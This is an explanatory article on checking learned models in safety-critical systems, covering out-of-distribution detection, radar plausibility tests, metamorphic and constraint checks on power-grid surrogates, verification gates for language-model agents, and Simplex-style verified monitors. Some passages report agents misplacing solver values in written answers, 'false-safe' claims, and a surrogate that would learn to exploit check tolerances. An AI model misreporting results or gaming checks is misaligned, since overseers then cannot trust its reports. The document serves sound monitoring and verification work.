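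A designer can also use the network's own confidence. Most classifiers end in a softmax layer, which turns raw scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. Sena Ferreira and colleagues point out that softmax only normalises the scores, even though the results look like probabilities, and that networks often give wrong answers with high confidence. Refined versions of these scores have shown promise in detecting unfamiliar inputs, but they seem to do worse at detecting the model's errors.

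Out-of-distribution detectors estimate how far an input departs from the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a car developed for Europe that encounters a Chinese traffic sign. A warning is useful because any safety claim about the car's sign detector holds only for the conditions it was developed for. The paper notes that a model also makes errors within those conditions, because of its structure or training. For example, GridSFM's line overloads on the South Carolina grid persisted after fine-tuning on that grid.

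Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic objection in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. Some detectors rely on the uncertainty of a prediction and others on the distance from the training data in the network's internal features, but neither quantity measures how unfamiliar an input is. A classifier can be uncertain about a blurred photograph of a common sign, but may not be uncertain about a new sign that resembles a common one. They argue that larger models and more data do not remove the resulting errors. Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would not catch every failure. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) observes that such work on object detectors has concentrated on new kinds of object and not on failures such as missed pedestrians.

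The problem is worse if the test examines a model's prediction instead of a measurement. Some controllers use a learned model to predict the state that would follow an action, then test whether that state looks familiar. *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling* (2026) proves that this test can fail when the model responds too weakly to the action. If the model predicts nearly the same familiar path for gentle and hard steering, the test accepts a manoeuvre whose real outcome is very different from the prediction.

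Learned simulators allow another kind of consistency test. *Round-Trip Consistency* (2026) uses a model of electrically conducting fluids that can run both forwards and backwards in time. If a run forwards and back does not return to its starting point, the prediction is suspect. Setting aside the 20% of predictions with the highest expected error reduced the average error of the rest by 15%, compared with 5% when the predictions furthest into the future were set aside instead. The test therefore provides some information about the error, but the predictions that pass are only moderately better than the full set.

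### Comparing a predicted car with its radar echo

*Physics-Based Plausibility Assessment of AI-Predicted Vehicle Parameters for Automotive Radar* (Engert, Zaumseil and Brandmeier, 2026) applies a model-based test to a neural network that estimates a car's position, size and heading from a single radar measurement. The paper focuses on heading, which determines where the car will go next and therefore whether a collision is likely.

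For a predicted car, a physical model calculates which sides should be visible to the radar, how strongly each part should reflect, and how many detections the spinning wheels should add. The researchers compare this expected radar signature with the observed one by the position, number and intensity of the detections. For each, they use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much one distribution has to shift to become the other. They repeat this for 21 headings, up to 10 degrees either side of the predicted one, and choose the heading with the best match.

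| Heading error in 1,192 test frames | Network alone | With the physical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.50° | 2.84° |
| 95th percentile | 11.16° | 9.37° |
| Frames with an error below 2° | 34.5% | 41.8% |
| Frames with an error of 5° or more | 23.7% | 15.9% |

The physical comparison removed about a third of the large errors, although the physical model is itself imprecise. When Engert and colleagues gave the model the true headings in a separate set of recordings, its corrections still averaged 3.35 degrees, about as large as the network's mean error. Combining the two presumably helps because their errors differ.

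The evidence comes from one car, recorded indoors by a stationary radar. The test set contains about ten passes of roughly 120 frames each. More than 5% of the network's errors exceeded 10 degrees, too large for the search to correct fully. The network and the physical model also use the same radar data, so a faulty radar could cause errors in both.

The method is better at correcting a heading than at rejecting one. The researchers rescale each of the three distances to run from 0 to 1 within every frame. The score therefore ranks the 21 headings against each other, and one always comes out best even if none fits the radar data well. Deciding whether to trust the detection at all would require a threshold on the original distances.

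### Describing the same grid in a different way

All these tests compare an output with some expectation of what it should be, whereas metamorphic testing compares a model's outputs with each other. In the three-bus grid, an engineer could swap the numbers of buses 1 and 2 throughout the input. This doesn't change the grid, so a surrogate should assign each physical generator the same output as before. If it doesn't, its answer depends on the numbering, and the engineer can see this without knowing the optimal dispatch.

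Peng and Jagadeesan Nair defined 13 such changes for AC-OPF and confirmed on a sample of cases that a conventional solver gave the same answer before and after a change. Eight alter labels or conventions, such as the order of rows or the choice of the bus with angle zero. The other five alter the bookkeeping, for instance by splitting a load in half at the same bus or adding a load of zero.

The tests covered 17 configurations: the released versions of GridSFM and LUMINA, and 15 untrained networks that represent common designs. Testing an untrained network does not measure accuracy, but if its output changes with the numbering, the design does not guarantee consistency. Every configuration failed at least six of the 13 tests at a tolerance of one millionth, and at least four at a tolerance of one thousandth. In a comparison on five grids, the typical change stayed within the stricter tolerance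 in only one test for GridSFM and four for LUMINA.

Reordering the rows of an input table changed the cost of GridSFM's dispatch by a median of 23% of the optimal cost, and adding a second, unconnected grid changed it by 50%. Adding an element that neither produced nor consumed power changed it by only 0.1%. Peng and Jagadeesan Nair also trained four models on cases described in several ways. The median discrepancy fell by 16% to 71% across the four models but remained hundreds of times above the strict tolerance.

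A model can give consistent outputs that are still infeasible. A surrogate that returns the dispatch (123, 27) under both numberings passes the test, even though that dispatch overloads the line. A network that gives nearly the same output for every input would also pass many of the tests. Failing a test does not prove that either answer is infeasible, because an AC-OPF problem can have several valid solutions. Metamorphic testing is therefore good at finding faults in the software or the design before a model goes into use, but it cannot show that an individual dispatch is feasible.

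### A plausible dispatch can overload a line

The dispatch (123, 27), which puts 91 MW on a line rated for 90 MW, passes range and balance tests. If the previous dispatch was (120, 30), each generator moves by only 3 MW, so the new dispatch can also pass a rate-of-change test. A second surrogate trained on the same data might well make the same error, so agreement between the two would be weak evidence that the dispatch respects the line's limit.

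A model-based test with a rough model, accurate to within 5%, cannot distinguish a line flow of 91 MW from one of 90 MW. To catch this overload, the test needs a model accurate to about 1%, and a designer who has one can run a constraint check instead.

Plausibility tests can also reject correct outputs. When the load rises from 150 to 160 MW, the optimal dispatch moves from (120, 30) to (110, 50). Suppose a rule rejects any dispatch that changes a generator's output by more than 15 MW from the previous dispatch, because larger changes have been rare. The rule would reject the optimal dispatch, in which generator 2 rises by 20 MW, but accept (125, 35), which raises both generators by 5 MW and puts 95 MW on the line.

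GridSFM offers a plausibility signal of its own. Besides a dispatch, it outputs an estimate of whether the case has any feasible dispatch at all. Kemabonta and colleagues compared this estimate with IPOPT's results, counting a case as infeasible if IPOPT failed to converge. This is only a proxy, since a solver can fail on a feasible case. IPOPT failed on 12 of the 500 South Carolina cases, and GridSFM flagged the following cases at a threshold of 0.5:

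| Version | Flagged among the 12 unsolved cases | Flagged among the 488 solved cases | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 12 | 488 | 0.50 |
| 10 scenarios | 10 | 311 | 0.59 |
| 100 scenarios | 0 | 0 | 0.65 |
| 1,000 scenarios | 0 | 0 | 0.78 |

The AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen unsolved case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen solved one, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The version with 1,000 scenarios ranked the cases best but flagged none, which suggests that a threshold of 0.5 is wrong for it, though twelve cases give little basis for setting a better one. On the Texas grid, no version flagged any cases, but only two of the 500 were unsolved, too few to draw a conclusion.

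Accuracy is a poor measure when faults are rare. A test that flags nothing would be correct in about 97.6% of the South Carolina cases. Even a perfect flag would show only whether a feasible dispatch exists, not whether GridSFM had found one.

### Missed faults and false alarms

A stricter threshold catches more faults but raises more false alarms. *TRIM* (2026) measures this trade-off for a monitor that uses the internal activations of a 3D object detector over several frames. The monitor's best version had a false-alarm rate of 24% when set to catch half of the errors. The rate rose to 64% when it was set to catch 90% of errors and 76% for 95%, and few vehicles could operate with a monitor that flags most correct detections.

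Even a much better test produces mostly false alarms if errors are rare. Suppose a detector makes one dangerous error in 1,000 frames, and a test catches 90% of these errors but raises a false alarm on 5% of the other frames. Per 1,000 frames, the test raises about 50 false alarms and an average of 0.9 correct ones, so about 98% of its alarms are false. Requiring several suspicious frames in a row would reduce false alarms but delay the response to a real error.

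The right balance depends on what the system does after an alarm. Sena Ferreira and colleagues note that emergency braking, a common default, may not be safe on a motorway. In *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, Guerin, Sena Ferreira and colleagues (2022) therefore propose judging a monitor by its effect on the whole system. They measure the hazard it removes (safety gain), the hazard that remains (residual hazard) and the loss of useful work (availability cost). A monitor that never raises an alarm has no availability cost and no safety gain. The safety gain can be negative if false alarms cause accidents.

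A threshold chosen on test data may also behave differently in use. *RESCUE* (2026) evaluates monitors for robots controlled by a model that takes in images and instructions. The researchers set one monitor to a false-alarm rate of 5% on validation data, but the rate reached 26.5% in the evaluation. Another had a false-alarm rate of only 2.3%, but the researchers estimated that its interventions still did more harm than good. Timing was part of the difficulty, since in more than half of the episodes where the comparison was possible, each monitor raised its alarm after the robot could no longer recover. The chance to recover often disappeared early in the episode, so a late alarm does not necessarily mean that the monitor was slow.

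### Where no exact constraint exists

A grid operator can replace many plausibility tests with constraint checks, because the equations and ratings are available. The tests are still useful for the measurements those checks use. If a faulty meter reads a load of 100 MW instead of 150 MW, a dispatch for the wrong load will pass the constraint check.

Perception outputs often can't be checked exactly. Sena Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a mobile robot that must not collide with people. An engineer can make this a precise rule by comparing the robot's braking distance with the laser-measured distance to the nearest obstacle. But a car that has to stop for pedestrians and only slow down for other vehicles must first tell them apart. No equation defines which pixels show a pedestrian, which is why designers use a learned model, so there is no residual to compute. A designer can only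 test for things that should be true if the detection is right, for example that a detected car persists from frame to frame and reflects radar as a car would.

These tests are most informative when the evidence comes from a separate source. Sena Ferreira and colleagues describe monitors that compare a camera network's output with lidar measurements, or use a second camera to find objects the first missed. Such comparisons work well for geometry. They help less with classification, because lidar can confirm that something is standing at the roadside but may not show whether it is a child or a post.

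## How does a constraint check work, and who checks the checker?

The dispatch (123, 27) passes plausibility tests because both generator outputs look normal for a load of 150 MW. A constraint check rejects it after calculating how much power each line would carry.

For the three-bus grid, the check uses the two proposed generator outputs, the load, and the grid's data (connections, reactances and ratings). The load comes from a meter, not from the surrogate. If the surrogate also predicts line flows, the check does not use them, because they may contain the same error as the dispatch. Solving the balance equations for the angles gives δ1 = 91 and δ2 = 59. The angle differences give flows of 91 MW on line 1-3, 59 MW on line 2-3 and 32 MW on line 1-2. The check then computes a residual for each constraint and compares it with a tolerance.

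| Quantity | Value (MW) | Limit (MW) | Residual (MW) | Tolerance (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total generation | 150 | 150 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Generator 1 | 123 | 0 to 140 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Generator 2 | 27 | 0 to 100 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Line 1-3 | 91 | 90 | 1 | 0.09 |

The overload on line 1-3 is eleven times the tolerance, so the check rejects the dispatch.

On an AC grid, if a model predicts voltages as well as a dispatch, the check can insert both into the power flow equations without solving them. Kemabonta and colleagues did this for GridSFM. At each bus, they took the generation, subtracted the load and the power that the predicted voltages would send into the lines, and reported the remainder. For each line, they compared the rating with the flow at whichever end carried more. If a model predicts only a dispatch, the check has to solve the equations first, and should reject the dispatch if it finds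 no solution.

A rejected dispatch can go to a conventional solver, which in this example would return (120, 30). Frequent rejections greatly reduce the speedup from using a surrogate. Goertzen and colleagues' surrogate was nearly 1,900 times faster than the solver, but if one case in ten went to the solver, the speedup would fall to about 10 times.

Other designs alert a person when they reject a command. *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) describes a check that uses a DC power flow calculation to test commands to a power grid. If the check rejects a command, it leaves the grid unchanged, lists the limits the command would break, and alerts an operator or a separately certified controller. On a 14-bus grid, the check took a median of 0.18 milliseconds.

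### Choosing tolerances

Kemabonta and colleagues ran IPOPT with a tolerance of 10⁻⁸, but checked every method's results against looser tolerances of 0.1% for line ratings, 0.1 MW for generators' active power, and 0.0001 per unit (0.01% of nominal) for voltages. They reported the power-balance mismatch without setting a threshold for it, so the 0.1 MW for total generation in the table above is an illustration.

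Tolerances of this size have little physical effect. In the three-bus grid, a tolerance of 0.09 MW on line 1-3 lets generator 1 produce 120.27 MW instead of 120 MW, which saves $5.40 an hour. But a model trained to pass the check at the lowest cost would probably learn to use the tolerance every time. A designer who can't accept any overload should set the limit in the check slightly below the real one.

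A result that passes one check only because of a tolerance can fail the next. Tsybina, Brunhoeber and colleagues (2026), in *AgentiGrid*, used a solver to find the cheapest dispatch for a grid with 10,000 buses. The dispatch left 25 buses close to the upper voltage limit of 1.1 per unit, and passed once they allowed for tolerances. They then simulated short circuits at four buses, each lasting about a tenth of a second. At the end of the 15-second simulations, between 32 and 67 buses exceeded the limit, by up to 0.00044 per unit. An excess this small is unlikely to damage anything, but all four cases failed the check on final voltages. The researchers suggest adjusting the limits in the first step until the dispatch is economical and also passes the simulation check.

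### Missing constraints and N-1 security

A check covers only the constraints written into it. A DC check, which treats every voltage as nominal, can accept a dispatch that would push a voltage out of its band. *Human-Supervised Artificial Intelligence Researchers in Electric Power Systems* (2026) says a power flow study must check the circuit equations, the voltage limits and the equipment limits, and report the accuracy of the solution. It also says researchers should give a reason whenever a check does not apply.

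N-1 security is also easy to leave out. To test for it, the check removes one component at a time, recalculates the flows and repeats all the comparisons. For the optimal dispatch (120, 30), the results are:

| Lost component | Consequence | Passes? |
|---|---|---|
| Line 1-2 | Line 1-3 carries 120 MW, 30 MW above its rating | No |
| Line 1-3 | Line 2-3 carries all 150 MW | Only if its rating allows |
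| Line 2-3 | Line 1-3 carries all 150 MW, 60 MW above its rating | No |
| Generator 1 | Generator 2 can supply only 100 MW | No |
| Generator 2 | Generator 1 can supply only 135 MW before line 1-3 reaches its rating | No |

The dispatch (90, 60) would keep the grid safe if line 1-2 failed, but it costs $4,200 an hour instead of $3,600. At a load of 150 MW, no dispatch can protect the grid against the other failures. The largest load this grid could serve with N-1 security is 90 MW, because line 1-3 has to carry the whole load if line 2-3 fails. A surrogate trained on dispatches without N-1 constraints would learn to run the grid at loads well above that limit, and a check that omitted those constraints would accept its output.

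The N-1 criterion requires one power flow calculation per component, which is manageable even on a large grid. Checking every pair of components (N-2) is much harder because a grid with 10,000 lines has about 50 million pairs. Engineers usually rank the pairs with a quick approximation and check only those that look worst.

*PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language-model agents choose what to check. The 39-bus grid had 46 lines, which gave 1,035 pairs of lines. An agent could check 80 pairs and had to find the 20 most severe. The strongest agent, based on GPT-5.5, found 30% of them on average. A simple rule that ranked pairs by how heavily loaded their lines were before the outage found 52%, and random choice found 8%. The rule also found the single worst pair in all eight versions of the grid, while the GPT-5.5 agent sometimes missed it. Mylonas and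 colleagues call a claim that a dangerous case is secure "false-safe" if no calculation supports it. Even the best method left about half of the 20 worst pairs unchecked, so its results could not establish that the grid was secure.

### Checking language-model agents

Language models without tools are poor constraint checkers. *PS-HalluBench* (Chowdhury, Rahman and Li, 2026) gave ten models 40 questions that asked which limits a grid would violate under given conditions. An answer was wrong if it missed a violation, invented one or named the wrong component. The models answered 21.75% correctly on average. GPT-5.4 did best with 62.5%, followed by GPT-5.1 with 32.5%. The test included no GPT-6 models, which may do better. But a solver can answer such questions in a fraction of a second, so there is little reason to rely on a language model's own arithmetic.

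Rojas and colleagues' design rule is that a solver's result counts only if it passes the verification gate. The gate returns pass or fail, along with a residual for each condition. Some conditions compare the solver's result with physical and operating limits. Others compare each number in the agent's written answer with the solver's value. If any residual exceeds its tolerance, the system may retry a limited number of times. If the retries also fail, it must report the failure instead of a number, which they call safe failure.

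One study compared three models (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5) on power flow problems, with and without a solver. Without the solver, the flows the models reported for a 118-bus grid missed the power balance by an average of 61 to 95 MW per bus. With it, the mismatch was below one millionth of a megawatt, as expected, because the solver did the calculation. The experiment mainly shows that the models called the right tools and passed on the results correctly.

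Access to a solver does not make an agent good at harder tasks. In another experiment, an agent based on the older GPT-4o had to repair grids with overloads, bad voltages or no power flow solution. It fixed 17 of 39 cases when it could simulate its changes and try again. The same model fixed 3 when it had to propose a single repair without simulation. Rojas and colleagues counted a repair only if a new power flow calculation showed no violations, so an agent's own claim of success did not count.

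Rojas and colleagues suggest a 1% tolerance for line flows when comparing the written answer with the solver's values. If the solver finds 90.5 MW on line 1-3 and the agent writes 90 MW, the written number passes but hides an overload. The check should therefore compare limits with the solver's values, never with the numbers in the text.

An answer can also contain correct numbers in the wrong places. Tsybina and colleagues tested agents based on four recent models (GPT-6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3) on their 10,000-bus grid. In all 120 sessions, the agents issued the right commands and correctly reported whether the limits were met. But in two sessions, GLM-5.3 gave the grid's lowest voltage, 0.963 per unit, as the initial voltage of a bus that was actually at 1.096. When the researchers added a load there, the voltage therefore appeared to drop by 0.026 per unit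 instead of 0.159. A check would miss this error if it only confirmed that each number occurs somewhere in the solver's output. It has to compare each number with the solver's value for the same bus and case.

Some designers use a second language model as the checker. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) compared this with other checks in 20 fault scenarios on a simulated chemical plant, where an agent proposed actions such as starting a spare pump or reducing the feed. Without any agent, the plant had to stop in 18 scenarios. With an agent based on the small model Llama 3.2 3B, it stopped in 13 if nothing checked the actions, in 15 if a second call to the same model judged them, and in 7 if fixed rules checked them. These rules tested, for example, whether the agent cited real measurements and had the authority to act. In one of two test series with GPT-5 nano, the corresponding figures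 were 9, 11 and 5.

Vyas and Mercangöz ran each combination once, so a difference of two stops may be chance. The advantage of the fixed rules is larger and appeared with both models, possibly because a judge based on the same model as the agent is likely to make the same mistakes. Fixed rules do not have this weakness, but as the researchers point out, an action's compliance with the rules does not show that the rules are right.

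### A benchmark with a deterministic evaluator

*Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) applies constraint checks to 41 families of engineering tasks, from short-circuit calculations to dispatch with N-1 security. An agent reads a task file and writes a structured solution. A deterministic evaluator, which always gives the same verdict on the same solution, then recomputes the relevant quantities and lists any violations. An infeasible solution scores zero, however close it comes to meeting the constraints, while a feasible one scores up to 1, depending on how it compares with a reference solution. For tasks with an exact numerical answer, the tolerance is 0.1%. The benchmark stores the agent's explanation but does not score it.

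In June 2026, Trashchenkov tested three agents: Codex with GPT-5.5, Cursor with Composer 2.5, and OpenCode with a free version of DeepSeek V4 Flash. Their solutions were feasible on 40, 40 and 39 of the 41 public tasks. On new cases that the agents could not have seen before, the figures were 41, 41 and 40, so there is no sign that they had memorised the public ones. Four other models, run through two different agent programs, had lower average scores on the public tasks:

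| Model | With OpenCode | With Aider |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 0.66 | 0.53 |

The program around the model mattered a great deal. GLM-4.6 lost almost half its score when run with Aider, a program designed for editing code. Most of the lost points came from wrong answers rather than formatting errors. The wrong answers included a fault current a thousand times too small and schedules that broke a battery's charge limits. Each figure comes from a single run, and the grids have only a few buses, so high scores do not show that an agent could handle a real network. Tsybina and colleagues' results from November 2026 are better evidence on scale, but their agents had to carry out only a few precisely specified steps.

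### Errors in the check itself

The benchmark's evaluator contained an error in one task, where an agent has to locate a fault on a distribution line from indicators that trip when fault current passes them. An indicator should trip only if the fault lies further down the line. Because of an off-by-one error, the evaluator's expected readings also included a trip at the far end of the faulty section, beyond the fault. All three agents named the section that matched the indicators and the customers' complaints, but the evaluator marked them wrong.

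Trashchenkov's own tests had not caught the error because the reference solver used the same function as the evaluator, so the two agreed, and the public example passed.

The same thing could happen in the three-bus grid. Suppose a programmer mixes up two line numbers, so that the software compares the flow on line 2-3 with the 90 MW rating of line 1-3. The dispatch (140, 10) puts 53.3 MW on line 2-3 and passes. If the solver uses the same function, it will return (140, 10) as the cheapest feasible dispatch, and the check will confirm it. But line 1-3 would carry 96.7 MW, which exceeds its rating. Calculating the flows for a single dispatch by hand would reveal the mistake. Trashchenkov's benchmark includes such hand-derived answers, but so far for only three of the 41 families.

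When every agent fails a task in the same way, Trashchenkov recommends treating the failure as a possible fault in the benchmark. This rule uncovered several other defects, such as unstated conventions and comparisons that were too strict. But a shared failure doesn't prove that the benchmark is wrong. All three agents also failed a task about scheduling stored energy, and the evaluator was right. The rule becomes less useful as tasks get harder and real failures become more common. Agents that learned from the same textbooks may also agree on a wrong answer.

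Conventional solvers need checking too. Kemabonta and colleagues ran three of them on the South Carolina grid and checked their solutions with the same evaluator. The solutions from IPOPT and MIPS exceeded no line ratings. Those from PIPS, the solver in the open-source package pandapower, exceeded ratings in 98.8% of cases, although PIPS had reported success. The costs of the PIPS solutions also differed from IPOPT's by a median of 0.9%, while IPOPT and MIPS had almost identical costs.

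Kemabonta and colleagues do not explain the overloads. They may arise because the programs define the limit differently. If a solver limits the current on a line and the voltage is 5% above nominal, the line can carry 5% more power than its rating in megavolt-amperes without violating the solver's constraint. Whatever the cause, a check that accepted every solution marked "converged" would have missed the overloads, and a surrogate trained on these solutions would have learned to reproduce them.

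Comparing two solvers can expose such problems, but it is a poor way to test an agent. Tsybina and colleagues point out that if an agent and an engineer use different programs, their results may differ for reasons unrelated to the agent. They therefore gave both the same software. This isolates the agent's mistakes but hides any error in the software, which affects both results equally, so the solver must be tested in a separate comparison.

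Even two solvers written by different teams will agree on a wrong answer if they read the same wrong data. In Rafy's first experiment, a random generator proposed 421 unsafe commands in 500 trials, and the check let none of them through. But Rafy used the same DC model, loads and ratings as the check to decide which commands were unsafe, so this result only confirms that the software applied its rules correctly. In a second experiment, the check kept its original data while the true values differed. With errors of up to 20% in the load at each bus, it accepted 5.63% of the unsafe commands. When the true line ratings were 20% below those in the data, it accepted 30.09%. Vyas and Mercangöz's plant simulations have a similar limitation to Rafy's first experiment, because the checks that predicted an action's effects used an exact copy of the simulated plant.

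In the three-bus grid, suppose the meter reads 150 MW but the load is 160 MW. The check accepts (120, 30), generator 1 makes up the missing 10 MW, and line 1-3 carries 96.7 MW. An error in the rating is just as serious. If line 1-3 can safely carry only 72 MW on a hot day, the accepted dispatch overloads it by 25%. Running the check with a limit of 72 MW all year would prevent this but raise the cost from $3,600 to $4,680 an hour, so it may be cheaper to measure the line's temperature and update the rating.

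## How does a verified monitor decide whether an action is safe over time?

A car approaches a broken-down lorry in its lane. The car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the gap is 52 m, and a learned controller chooses a new acceleration every 0.5 s. The speed limit is 25 m/s, and the brakes can decelerate the car at up to 5 m/s². The controller has not accounted for the lorry and requests an acceleration of 2 m/s², which is ordinary in traffic.

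After one cycle, the car would be travelling at 20 + 2 × 0.5 = 21 m/s. It would have covered 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 10.25 m, leaving a gap of 41.75 m. Both values would be within their limits, since the car would be below 25 m/s and would not have hit anything. But a car braking at a constant rate b from speed v needs v²/(2b) to stop, which here is 21²/10 = 44.1 m. Even if the car then braked fully, it would hit the lorry at almost 5 m/s. If it brakes now instead, it needs only 40 m and stops with 12 m to spare.

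A verified monitor refuses the request because it compares the stopping distance after the cycle with the gap after the cycle.

### The recoverable set

The recoverable set contains the states from which the fallback controller can keep the system within its limits from then on. For the car, the fallback is to brake at 5 m/s², and a state consists of the gap d and the speed v. A state is recoverable if its spare distance, the gap that would remain after a full stop, is not negative:

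d − v²/(2b) ≥ 0

The spare distance is 12 m now and would be −2.35 m after the requested acceleration. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it satisfies all limits at that moment. The state after the acceleration is admissible but not recoverable.

Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, give a general definition. Write f(s, a) for the state that follows when the system is in state s and takes action a, and β(s) for the fallback's action. The recoverable set R is the largest set that contains no unsafe state and satisfies

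if s is in R, then f(s, β(s)) is in R

The monitor accepts a proposed action a only if f(s, a) is in R. Otherwise the fallback acts.

Braking meets this definition. If the car brakes for a time t, it uses up vt − ½bt² of the gap, and its stopping distance shrinks by the same amount, so the spare distance does not change. Safety then follows by induction, because the car starts in a recoverable state, every accepted action leads to another recoverable state, and after every refusal the fallback keeps the state recoverable. The guarantee therefore has no time limit, even though the monitor checks only one cycle ahead.

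A system can also break a limit in the middle of a cycle. A robot arm, for example, might swing through an obstacle and end the cycle safely on the other side. A two-part test prevents this by requiring every state the system can reach during the cycle to be safe and every state it can reach at the end to be recoverable. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes such a test as one way to extend earlier designs to systems with several switching controllers. For the car, the second part is enough because the gap only shrinks while the car moves forward.

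The braking example separates the three kinds of check:

| | Plausibility test | Constraint check | Verified monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Is 2 m/s² a normal request? | Will speed and gap be within limits after this cycle? | Will the car still be able to stop after this cycle? |
| Knowledge needed | Normal ranges and past values | The limits and a model of the next cycle | The same, plus the fallback's behaviour and a proof |
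| Guarantee | None | The checked limits hold at the checked moment, if the data and model are right | The limits hold from then on, if the proof's assumptions hold |
| Typical failure | Accepts a dangerous request that looks normal | Accepts a request that makes a later violation unavoidable | Refuses safe requests, or relies on an assumption that is false |
| Verdict here | Accept | Accept | Refuse |

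### Computing the switching test

Phan and colleagues list three ways to implement the switching rule, which differ in how often they interrupt the learned controller needlessly. The simplest shrinks the recoverable set by the furthest the state can move in one cycle, and switches to the fallback whenever the current state is outside the smaller set, regardless of what the controller has proposed. In the braking example, the car can lose up to about 17 m of spare distance in one cycle, when it accelerates from 24 to 25 m/s. It has only 12 m to spare, so the test would make it brake even if the controller had asked to hold its speed.

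The second method simulates the proposed action for one cycle. Holding the speed at 20 m/s leaves a gap of 42 m, which is more than the stopping distance of 40 m, so the method accepts this action. It would also accept an acceleration of up to about 0.9 m/s². The third method, for systems with uncertain behaviour, computes all the states that the system might reach in one cycle and requires every one to be recoverable.

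All three methods need a description of the recoverable set, which is harder to obtain for most systems than for a car on a straight road. If the plant and the fallback are linear, engineers can compute the set in advance. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes it as an ellipsoid containing the states x with xᵀPx < 1 for a suitable matrix P, so the monitor needs only a few multiplications per cycle. There is no such general method for nonlinear systems. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that formulas worked out in advance take very little computation at run time, but become too conservative if their safety certificate covers too few states.

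A monitor can also do more of its computation while the system runs. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) computes the set of positions a vehicle could reach over a short horizon. If this set touches an obstacle or the set another vehicle could reach, a safety controller takes over.

### The Simplex architecture

Most of these monitors follow the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha, Danbing Seto and colleagues developed in the 1990s. It has a capable but unverified controller, a simple verified one, and a verified decision module that switches between them. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* compares the architecture to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

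Simplex was originally meant to let engineers upgrade software without stopping a factory. Critical systems often ran copies of one program on several computers and followed the majority. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, pointed out that if engineers upgrade a minority of the copies, the others outvote them and nothing improves, but if they upgrade the majority and the new version has a bug, the system fails. In Simplex, the computers instead vote on whether the one in control keeps the plant within agreed requirements, so its output need not match theirs. A single upgraded computer can therefore take control and improve the result. In a simpler demonstration without voting, the researchers had one personal computer balance an inverted pendulum and invited the audience to insert bugs into the control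 program while it ran. They report that the changes could improve the control but not degrade it.

Sha explains the principle with a sorting program in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but cannot verify a fast one. They can let the fast program reorder the list, check that the result is in order, and run the slow program if the result is wrong or late. In a control system, it may be impossible to tell whether a command is the right one, so Sha's rule is to accept a command unless it could take the system outside its stability margin.

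The architecture still requires proof, but of smaller components. Sha lists three properties that engineers have to verify: faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple component, the simple component runs on time, and it works correctly despite the faults that the design allows for. If the learned controller can use up all the processor's time, for example, even a correct braking rule may not run in time.

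### Choosing a fallback

The choice of fallback determines the recoverable set, and so how much freedom the learned controller has. If the car's fallback could brake at 8 m/s², stopping from 21 m/s would take only 27.6 m and the monitor would accept the acceleration. But the car can brake that hard only on a road with good grip, so the guarantee would hold in fewer conditions. A car that could also steer around the lorry would have an even larger recoverable set, but the proof would have to cover steering and the neighbouring lane. The monitor therefore refuses an action when this particular fallback could no longer guarantee safety, even if the action would not necessarily lead to an accident.

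Stopping is not always possible. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which keeps aircraft from flying into the ground with a fixed fallback manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls up. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated main flight controller and a simpler one based on the control laws of the older 747. While the main controller is in use, the aircraft should stay within the conditions that the simpler one can handle.

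Some fallbacks can do very little. Phan and colleagues simulated an artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. Too much insulin can lower blood sugar dangerously, and the pump cannot remove insulin it has already delivered. The fallback can only switch the pump off, so the monitor has to block an excessive dose well before blood sugar reaches its lower limit. Their recoverable set accounts only for the danger of low blood sugar, so the monitor would not prevent blood sugar from rising too far if the pump stayed off too long.

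### Returning control to a neural network

In the original Simplex design, a controller that made one unsafe proposal stayed disabled until someone re-enabled it. This works for testing a software upgrade, but a neural network that makes occasional mistakes would soon be disabled. Phan and colleagues' neural version of Simplex returns control to the network automatically and retrains it while the fallback is active.

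In a test of the monitor, a simulated rover drives to a target among 12 obstacles. The rover's top speed is 0.8 m/s and its brakes can slow it by 1.6 m/s². At top speed, the fallback takes over if the next step would bring an obstacle closer than 0.41 m, which is the sum of a 0.2 m stopping distance, a 0.2 m safety distance and 1 cm for blind spots between sensors. The network regains control only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 m away. Without the gap between these two thresholds, control could pass back and forth at every step.

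During 10,000 runs, the fallback took over in 456, and each step under its control provided an update for the network. The researchers then tested the network without the monitor on 1,000 starting positions:

| | Before retraining | After about 71,000 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with an unrecoverable action | 100 | 8 |
| Runs that reached the target | 865 | 970 |
| Runs that ran out of time | 35 | 22 |

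Another three million steps of ordinary training helped less than these 71,000 updates, presumably because the updates came from situations where the network made mistakes. But the obstacles were in the same places during training and testing, so a new course could bring back some of the errors. The retrained network still proposed an unrecoverable action in 8 runs, so it needed the monitor.

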